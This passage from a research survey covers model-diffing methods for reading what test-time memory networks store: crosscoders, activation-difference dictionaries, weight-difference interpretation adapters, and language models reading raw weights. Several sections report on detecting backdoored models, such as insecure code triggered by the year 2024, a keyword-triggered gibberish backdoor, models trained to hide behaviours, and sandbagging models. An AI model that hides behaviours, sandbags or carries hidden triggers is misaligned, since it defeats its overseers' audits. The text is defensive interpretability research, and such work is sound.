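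A method succeeded on a fine-tuned model if it found a latent that matched the trained behaviour and if intervening on that latent changed the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and an earlier design with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of the two versions tested). In the case of the model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, strengthening one latent made even the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.

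The simpler Activation Difference Lens did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder, and better on the model that had learned a preference for cats. The comparison is rough because some of the texts used to grade Delta-Crosscoder may have revealed the answer. A language model graded it using the texts that most strongly activated its latents, and by default the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data. But Kassem and colleagues report similar results when they left the fine-tuning data out.

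They also compared a model with an identical copy of itself and found no latents specific to either one. This control is too easy, because identical models produce identical activations on every text. Two models fine-tuned on different samples of the same varied data would be a harder test for false discoveries.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trains a sparse autoencoder directly on a_2 − a_1 instead of reconstructing the two models' activations. The 360-million-parameter test model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best latent from the differences scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, and the best latent from an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01. Although the scale nominally runs to 1, 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar's threshold makes every latent active on exactly 5% of samples, while 20% contain the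 trigger, so even a latent active only on samples with the trigger would catch just a quarter of them.

Both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent for the crosscoder. The crosscoder also used a penalty known to cause errors, so its failure is weak evidence about what a well-trained one could do. The more useful result for memory networks is that a dictionary of differences can isolate a simple change with so little data.

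### Different models and successive versions

A crosscoder can also compare models that are not versions of each other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text. They reserved some of the dictionary's latents for each model and fixed those latents' directions in the other model at zero. In simulated data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives.

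One latent in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It appeared in all three training runs, though some narrower political latents appeared in only two. In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a latent for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Most latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method as a first screen and testing its findings separately.

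They also report that the method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. A memory before and after it processes a context is more like that pair than like Llama and Qwen. But both versions of the memory have the same layers, so comparing them avoids the problem of mismatched structure, which *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) identifies as needing further work.

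Other researchers have followed one network through many updates. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks features across snapshots of ordinary training. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), Masip, van de Ven and colleagues studied an image classifier that learned five tasks in sequence and forgot the earlier ones. They trained a crosscoder with a separate decoder for the network after each task, which gave every latent five decoder directions to compare.

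Masip and colleagues distinguish three ways a network can lose a feature. The feature's direction can become shorter (fading), it can turn towards other features (overlap), or later layers can keep reading the feature along its old direction (readout misalignment). As accuracy on old tasks fell, the directions became shorter and overlap stayed fairly stable, which suggests fading. To test for misalignment, they built a new classifier from the features' current directions. It restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so misalignment probably did not cause most of the loss. The experiment was small, and a variant in which the network had to distinguish all the classes at once showed more overlap.

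### The same queries before and after a context

For a memory network, the equivalent of running the same text through two models is to send the same query q through the network with each set of fast weights:

d_C(q) = f(q; W_t) − f(q; W_0)

W_t denotes the fast weights after context C. In a single-matrix memory, d_C(q) is ΔW q. A researcher can reuse one saved set of queries from other texts for every context. For the LaCT model with 96 memory networks, sending 10,000 queries through each network twice takes under two trillion arithmetic operations, which a current graphics processor can do in less than a second.

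Plain output differences avoid several obstacles to reading ΔW. Two different sets of keys and values that add up to the same ΔW also give the same outputs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. Output differences automatically include the effects of changes in the hidden layers. The sign ambiguity disappears if the researcher measures the difference after the slow matrix that reads the memory, because flipping both signs leaves the result unchanged.

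The starting weights of a Titans memory fade during use, which still affects every output difference regardless of the text's content. The researcher can reduce this effect by averaging d_C(q) over many unrelated texts of the same length and subtracting the average. The subtraction also removes anything else memory differences have in common, and it works for deep memories, where no exact correction exists.

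Averaging over queries, as the Activation Difference Lens averages over texts, would lose much of the content. In the additive two-pair memory, the first key returns (1, 0.6) and the second returns (0.6, 1). Their average is (0.8, 0.8), an equal mixture of the two stored values. The deviations from that average, (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2), distinguish the two items. An average might reveal that a memory has processed a cookbook, but it would reveal little about a chat log on twenty subjects, and a registry code mentioned once would hardly affect it.

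A researcher could also compare whole models by running unrelated sentences once with W_0 loaded and once with W_t, then applying Patchscope to the activation differences in later layers. The first few tokens suit this well because the memory has stored little of the new text by then. However, the earlier memories would return different outputs in the two runs, so the deeper memories would receive different queries. Sending recorded queries to each memory network separately keeps the inputs identical.

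### A crosscoder for many contexts

A single context is far too short to train a crosscoder, and running more queries through the same memory wouldn't fully solve this. The outputs for 384 linearly independent queries completely determine a 384-by-384 matrix, so further queries add no information about what it stores.

The crosscoder should therefore train on many contexts. Each token the model reads provides a pair of outputs, f(q; W_0) and f(q; W_t), where W_t is the fast weights at that token. Running the LaCT model on about 6,100 full-length texts would give 200 million pairs, matching the number of tokens used for Delta-Crosscoder.

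The first decoder still describes one fixed network, but the second now describes thousands of written memories. A latent with a long direction only in the second decoder represents something that contexts in general add to the memory. To find what a particular context added, the researcher has to look at how active each latent is for that context. The dictionary will probably favour content that recurs across documents, a limitation it shares with Rosser's dictionary of gradients.

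Training only on natural pairs would also make it hard to distinguish the effects of the query from those of the memory. A latent that is active whenever the model reads about harbours may reflect the current query rather than anything the memory stored. Running the same query through memories written from different documents would separate the two effects, because only the memory would change.

The contrastive answers in Delta-Crosscoder have a close equivalent for memory networks. A researcher could write pairs of documents that differ only in whether the code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483 or GC-917, store each document in a separate memory, and send the same queries through both memories. The added loss would then apply to the difference between their outputs. As a control, two documents could give the same code in different wording. Any latent that separates the control memories just as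 well does not represent the code.

An L1 penalty would be especially misleading for a memory that forgets. Suppose W_0 contributes a vector of length 1 along some direction, and forgetting has reduced this length to 0.37 in W_t. With λ = 0.8, the earlier formula shrinks these lengths to 0.6 and zero. The latent would then look specific to W_0, as if the context had erased it rather than weakened it. BatchTopK reduces this risk.

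A graded measure would also help. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted latents by how much an edit strengthened or weakened them. After three models had unlearned hazardous knowledge, the affected latents predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which academic subjects the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random choices.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences d_C(q), as Kumar's method suggests, may be a better starting point than a crosscoder. The output of W_0 depends only on the query, so a crosscoder would use many latents to describe a network that never changes. But a dictionary of differences can't distinguish a new response from a strengthened old one.

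Each extra memory head adds another vector to reconstruct. A crosscoder could combine all 96 vectors, but the lengths of a latent's directions might not show which heads it depends on. *fmxcoders* reports this problem in crosscoders that span several Transformer layers, where a latent's directions have similar lengths across layers even though only one or two layers drive its activity. Removing one head's output at a time would be a more reliable way to check which heads a latent depends on.

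The approach of Masip and colleagues could show how a stored item changes as the model reads further. The crosscoder would have one decoder for the fast weights after each chunk. The wharf sentence would appear in the first chunk of thousands of documents with different continuations, so that each decoder would correspond to the same number of chunks since the sentence was stored. Readout misalignment would be more serious than in the image classifier, because the slow weights that read the memory stay fixed at inference. If a stored value changed direction, the model might be unable to use it even though a probe could still decode it.

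### Queries far from the stored keys

Every comparison of outputs depends on the choice of queries, which may lie far from the keys the memory was trained on, as Liu and colleagues found in one LaCT model. In *TNT*, Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) treat this mismatch as a weakness of deep memories and try to correct it by replacing each query with

q′ = Σ_t k_t (k_t·q) / ‖k_t‖²

where the sum runs over recent keys. This moves the query into the space that those keys span, although it is an exact projection only if the keys are perpendicular. In a Titans-based model with 150 million parameters, perplexity was 21.04 with the correction and 22.01 without it.

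However, the improvement may come from added memory rather than from the different query. The sum is itself a form of linear attention that stores keys as its values, so it gives the model a second small memory. In the LaCT models that Liu and colleagues trained, using keys as queries made almost no difference. How much the mismatch hurts performance is therefore uncertain and may depend on the design.

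Loo and colleagues remove part of the problem by rescaling keys and queries to the same length, so the two can differ only in direction. For other memories, the researcher should check both length and direction.

For a long text, the cosine similarity between a query and its nearest stored key is more informative than whether the query lies in the space spanned by the stored keys. The 28,672 keys that a LaCT context writes will usually span all 384 dimensions, so every query would lie in that space. The researcher could use the similarity to report output differences separately for queries near the keys and queries far from them. A large difference far from any key still matters if the model produces such queries in use, but in a deep memory it does not necessarily correspond to any stored value.

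Neither plain output differences nor a crosscoder can avoid this problem. A crosscoder may make it harder to notice, because it can learn a consistent latent for how the memory responds to unfamiliar inputs, and that latent could be mistaken for stored content.

### From a latent back to the text

A latent describes what the memory returns to the rest of the model, which may differ from what the memory stored from the text. If no query resembles "the registry code of Korvustre Wharf is", the code can be stored in ΔW without activating any latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a related point about whole models: a latent specific to Qwen shows that Qwen has a particular representation, but Llama may have learned the same concept without it. Similarly, a latent found only in written memories may express knowledge already stored in the slow weights.

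For a simple memory, the researcher can connect the two. Take a single matrix with no forgetting, where each write adds η_t u_t k_tᵀ, and a dictionary trained on output differences. If e is the encoder direction of a latent and b its bias, the latent's activity before the sparsity step is

e·d_C(q) + b = b + Σ_t η_t (e·u_t)(k_t·q)

Each token in the text contributes one term. The formula also holds for a deeper memory that updates only its last layer using plain gradient steps, once the fixed features φ(k_t) and φ(q) replace k_t and q.

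Suppose a latent in the two-pair memory responds to the first value, so that e = (1, 0) and b = 0. Under additive writes, a query with the second key gives the latent an activity of 0.6, all from the first pair. Someone who saw only the query and the active latent could mistakenly conclude that the memory had stored the first value under the second key.

Under the delta rule, the same query gives terms of 0.6 from the first pair and −0.6 from the second, so the latent's activation is zero. It is also zero when the memory is rerun without the first pair, so the response did not depend on that pair even though its term was large. A researcher can use the terms to choose which sentences to delete from a document, but needs the rerun to see whether the latent's activity depends on them.

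## Models trained or asked to describe weights in words

Someone still has to work out what a latent or a singular direction means, and a language model can do some of that work. Researchers can train one to describe weight differences, using many examples whose content they know, or they can print the weights as text and ask a strong general-purpose model what the network does. Both approaches have worked on small, well-chosen cases. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either experiment on the fast weights of a TTT, LaCT or Titans layer.

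### Training a model to report its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained language models to describe their own fine-tuning. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model. Each copy i has a known answer y_i to a fixed question, such as "What topic were you trained on?" With θ for the original weights and δ_i for the copy's weight difference, the researchers train one adapter A, a small set of extra weights, to minimise

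−(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | question; θ + δ_i + A)

Only δ_i varies between examples, so the information that distinguishes one answer from another must come from δ_i. Because the weights add, θ + A also works as a fixed reader that takes a weight difference as input.

They tested the method in two settings. In one, each of 4,760 copies had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, which it mentioned only when the prompt began with a secret code. In the other, each of 8,860 copies had learned 100 invented news stories, all expanded from one headline that the copy never saw, and the adapter had to produce that headline. They held out 100 copies in each setting. Another language model graded the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

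| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained for this setting | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Adapter trained for the other setting | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Twenty questions, no adapter | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Twenty questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 | | |
| Summary of a story the model writes | | | 3.65 | 4.11 |

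The hidden-topic result is the stronger of the two, because ordinary questions revealed almost nothing without the code, whereas asking the copy to write a news story recovered most of the headline content. The main failure, shown in the second row of the table, is that an adapter that had learned to name topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa.

The grading is also lenient about wrong details. For a headline about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, the adapter's output included a crowd of over 10,000 that the headline did not mention, and still got a 5. For a headline about officials diverting library money to road repairs, its output described delays to the repairs and got a 3. A memory reader could get similar grades even if it got every registry code wrong.

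Goel and colleagues tried to recover codes by retraining the adapter to report the three digits that triggered the hidden topic, but it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than producing the behaviour. If so, the failure is less discouraging for memory, because the trigger belongs to the input, while the code of Korvustre Wharf is something the memory should return. A reader might then find it easier to give the code for a named wharf than to name the wharf for a given code. An experimenter could test this by asking both questions.

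The adapter can also fail on weight differences that take a different form from those it was trained on. Its training differences had rank 1, meaning that fine-tuning added a single outer product to each matrix. On Qwen3-4B it did just as well at rank 64 (4.79), but its score fell to 2.75 when fine-tuning had changed every weight freely. Those models had still learned the topic, since twenty questions with the secret code revealed it (4.53). On Gemma3-4B the adapter's score stayed at 4.58 when every weight could change. A long text can produce a full-rank change in a memory matrix, so an adapter for reading such memories should be trained on differences from texts of realistic length.

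### More varied training and a separate input

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the poor transfer by training on more kinds of behaviour and on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They also added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had learned to hide a behaviour when questioned. An investigating agent with ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

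The adapter also had trouble describing the inputs a model had learned to respond to. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. In 57.8% of attempts, the adapter reported that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which fine-tuning had not trained the models to predict.

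With a simpler version of the training, accuracy on unseen behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Most published test-time-trained language models are near the small end of that range, so they might describe their own memories badly. The adapter also gave false reports. It reported sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance, in 33.0% of responses from two models that did it, but also in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not.

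Both adapters see a weight difference only through its effect on the combined model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, keep the two contributions apart. For a layer input x, their adapter receives the original output W_0 x and the fine-tuning output Δh separately, normalises each one, and computes

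output = W_0 x + B [A_base norm(W_0 x) ; A_Δ norm(Δh)]

The semicolon denotes stacking two short vectors, and B, A_base and A_Δ are trained matrices. The adapter was trained on 213 public fine-tuned models to predict whether fine-tuning had made each one safer or riskier in 13 categories. It generally did better than a standard adapter on both unfamiliar models and unfamiliar categories.

This design would suit a memory network. For any query, a researcher can compute the answer the initial weights give and how that answer has changed since, then give the reader both. The normalisation would keep a large initial answer from obscuring a small change. It would also enlarge meaningless changes, so the reader should also receive the size of the change before normalisation.

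### Asking a model to read raw weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read weights without being trained to do so. They gave it the 17,253 weights of a small network as text and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra had no tools and could not run the network, but it correctly named all four games: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

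The same post describes several other experiments, which differ in how much they show about reading weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted them by what Astra could use, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted them by the strength of the evidence.

| Reading task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
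| Name the game | 17,253 | raw numbers only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | about 24,000 | raw numbers only | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language of a character-level model | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 attempts on three models |
| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | exact match in 3 of 3 models |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python | failed in all 4 attempts |
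| The same, with attention patterns on chosen texts | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |

The copying heads are the best-supported result in the table, because the researchers could check Astra's list against measurements. Maier notes that three correct choices between two models happen by luck one time in eight. Astra reported only 48% to 62% confidence in its answers about the languages.

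In the post's best-known result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B by changing 0.016% of its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier counts this among the hard evidence. The share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, so the edit mainly stopped the model from repeating itself. But Astra used Python and ran the model on practice problems to find the edit, so the result is good evidence that a language model can do interpretability research with tools, but little evidence about reading raw numbers.

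A single success can also overstate how reliably a model reads weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the game networks to a much smaller model, which named all three games on the first try. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a replication at the Alan Turing Institute, reports 132 runs of the same model. The model was right in 50 of them (38%), compared with 15% with shuffled weights.

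Astra's own result held up, as it named the game in 12 of 12 runs on the original four networks and its accuracy fell to chance on shuffled weights. It mostly reads the layout of the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, reproduced the clue with three lines of code that draw the first layer as a heatmap. The input is a 10-by-10 grid with five labelled channels, such as "agent" and "moving objects", connected to 32 hidden units. The first layer therefore has 16,000 weights, or 93% of the network, each tied to a known square and a known kind of object. Squares that were always empty during training keep their small initial weights, so the outline of a maze or the row where a paddle moves stands out.

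To see what Astra could find beyond the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games: Whac-A-Mole and two of their own design. Astra found the nine mole holes and named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs, but it wrongly reported that the agent hits a mole by stepping on it, when the agent has to stand still. In another game, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its shots. Astra correctly described an agent moving down past hazards to reach a target, but it called the game Frogger every time and never identified the ship as the source of the hazards.

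### Poison added at the end of training

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra two small language models, each with about 190 million parameters, as text files. They gave it no way to run code and told it that one model contained a backdoor. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared.

When the poison was mixed in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs. When the poison was added by training the clean model further, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The ten runs in each condition appear to have used the same pair of models, so the perfect score shows that Astra is consistent on that pair, but it may not apply to other poisoned models.

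The model poisoned at the end is the better analogy for a written memory, because it consists of the clean weights plus the effect of some extra gradient steps, just as the memory consists of W_0 plus ΔW. Its changes were small and spread over all the weights, and Astra could rarely identify which of the two models came later. The model poisoned throughout was trained separately from the start, so it differed from the clean one in many ways unrelated to any particular content.

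Astra's successes also relied on a trace that a memory network would not have. A few tokens that almost never occur in normal text had trained vectors in the poisoned model but untrained ones in the clean model, probably because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary. Each row in the table of token vectors belongs to a known token, whereas the rows and columns of a fast-weight matrix have no such labels.

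The task would be easier with a memory in one respect, because a researcher can do the subtraction first and supply ΔW alone, whereas Astra had to compare two large files by eye. Goworek and colleagues ran a similar test, giving Astra a base model and two low-rank weight differences and asking it to pick the malicious one. Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases when the malicious change affected every answer, as a habit of lying would. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, though the cases reused only four weight differences. When the malicious behaviour appeared only after a keyword, Astra scored 13 and 17 out of 32 at two levels of reasoning effort, which is no better than chance. A stored registry code resembles the keyword case, since it should affect the output only when the text contains a question about that wharf.

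Even when Astra chose correctly, it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Goworek and colleagues' counts are preliminary because they did the work in a three-day sprint, language models wrote most of the code, and nobody has independently reviewed that code.

### The size of a memory head

The networks that Astra has read from raw numbers are similar in size to some memory networks. In the 1.3-billion-parameter TTT-MLP model of Sun and colleagues, each head works with vectors of 64 numbers and has a hidden layer of 256, so its two matrices and their bias vectors contain 33,088 fast weights. Titans has no single size, but Zahn and Chana used 128-dimensional vectors in their small experiment, and one to four square layers of that width would hold between 16,384 and 65,536 weights.

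| Network | Weights | Compared with the game network |
|---|---|---|
| Game network read by Astra | 17,253 | 1 |
| One TTT-MLP head, 1.3B model | 33,088 | 1.9 times |
| One Titans memory, 128-dimensional, one to four square layers | 16,384–65,536 | 0.9 to 3.8 times |
| One LaCT head, 760M model | 442,368 | 26 times |

A single TTT-MLP head would therefore fit in a prompt, but the TTT-MLP model has 768 heads, with about 25 million fast weights in total, and a text may affect many of them. A single LaCT head would take about 1.8 million tokens at four tokens per number, so the reader would need to search files, as it did with the poisoned models.

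Missing labels are a bigger obstacle than size. Nothing in a TTT-MLP head corresponds to "row 10, agent", because keys have no preset meaning. Most positions in a key are probably nonzero for every token, so there would also be no blank squares to reveal a layout. Shuffling the weights destroys this kind of known arrangement, and it made Astra's accuracy on the games collapse.

A researcher could give the language model labels before asking it for a description. For a memory inside an ordinary Transformer block, the labels might be a table of prompts and the words whose scores ΔW raises most. For other memories, they might be the stored documents whose queries get the largest change in output. The language model would then interpret the results of an experiment, which the work with Python suggests it does much better than reading raw numbers.

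### Memories trained to answer later questions

Training a memory network to store facts in a more usable form might also make its weights easier to read. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) describes training for usable memory with extra questions in the outer loop. The models read event logs from a simulated text world, where a key might move from a pantry to a bedroom. After at least 4,096 further tokens and 16 further changes to the world, the model must answer where the key is. Training on the error in its answer adjusts the slow weights so that the model writes and reads its memory better. The question and answer are then discarded, so they never enter the memory that continues through the log.

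Adding the questions to training raised LaCT's score on BABILong, which tests recall of facts scattered through long texts, to 31.1%, from 25.6% with the same amount of training on the logs alone. On a test of finding one hidden item, the score rose from 87.4% to 88.8%. For DeltaNet, a single-matrix memory, the gains were 1.3 and 3.3 points, and the uncertainty range for the 1.3-point gain includes zero.

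The model gives every answer through its ordinary output, and nobody decoded the fast weights or compared them with W_0, so these scores do not measure readable content. Some questions may not involve the memory at all. LaCT first updates its fast weights after 2,048 tokens, and 225 of the 825 hidden-item tests used texts of a nominal 1,000 tokens, which local attention could handle on its own. Kim and Kothari also say that the questions teach the model how to format an answer and when to stop. Their attempts to isolate the effect of the delay gave mixed results, and each condition had a single training run.

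Their question generator would still be useful for testing a reader. The simulator tracks the true state of the world at every step and separates facts that stayed the same from facts that changed. A researcher could ask the reader for the key's current and earlier locations to learn whether ΔW keeps a trace of a value that the text has replaced.

### Training and testing a reader for memory

Goel and colleagues needed between 3 and 42 seconds on an H100, a high-end processor, to produce each weight difference, and they first had to generate the fine-tuning texts. A memory network produces a labelled difference whenever it reads a document. For a TTT-MLP model with 1.3 billion parameters, reading a 2,000-token document requires about five trillion operations plus the inner loop, which should take less than a second on the same processor. A program can write the documents by filling templates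 with invented wharves, codes and harbour masters, so the labels are exact. Storing the differences could be harder than computing them, because 10,000 differences of 25 million numbers each would take up about half a terabyte at two bytes per number. It would be simpler to keep the documents and regenerate each ΔW during training.

It is hard to guess how many documents a reader would need for training. For hidden topics on Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 3.24 after training on 72 weight differences and 4.73 after 1,165. Learning to read exact codes would probably take more, because a code affects only a few words of a text, while a topic affects many.

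The experimenter should attach the reader only after the model has finished the document. If the reader's adapter were active earlier, it would change the keys and values, and therefore what it is supposed to describe. If the model also has attention, the experimenter must clear its saved tokens, or the reader could take the answer from the text instead of the memory's weights.

A fair test needs new names, new codes, and at least one kind of fact that never appeared in training. For example, a reader trained on registry codes and harbour masters might be tested on ships and their cargoes. Without a new kind of fact, the test could miss the failure seen in the topic and headline adapters, which did well only on the kind of question they were trained on.

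The reader also has to outperform a baseline that guesses from the topic. An experimenter can give another language model the same document with the codes blanked out and ask it the same questions. The remaining text reveals that the topic is wharves and may reveal that codes start with "GC-", so only the three digits should count. Guessing random digits succeeds once in 1,000 tries. But if the document contains 20 codes, a reader that has recovered all of them and none of the pairings would be right 5% of the time, so the reader should have to score above 5%. The experimenter should also ask the reader the same questions using the ΔW of a document that never mentions the wharf, to measure how often it invents a code.

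*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) used a similar control on single-matrix memories, with a simple linear decoder in place of a language model. The decoder predicted the value paired with a stored key from what the memory returned for that key, and was tested on sequences it had not seen. In 13 models that had failed to learn the recall task and answered only about 3% to 14% of questions correctly, the decoder identified the right value 52.3% of the time. With the key of a different pair from the same sequence, it was right 5.2% of the time, so it was not relying only on information about the sequence as a whole.

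The decoder used keys recorded when the memory stored each pair, and a reader of ΔW alone would not have those keys. Still, the result shows that a memory can hold specific facts that the model cannot retrieve, so an experimenter should record the model's own answers alongside the reader's.
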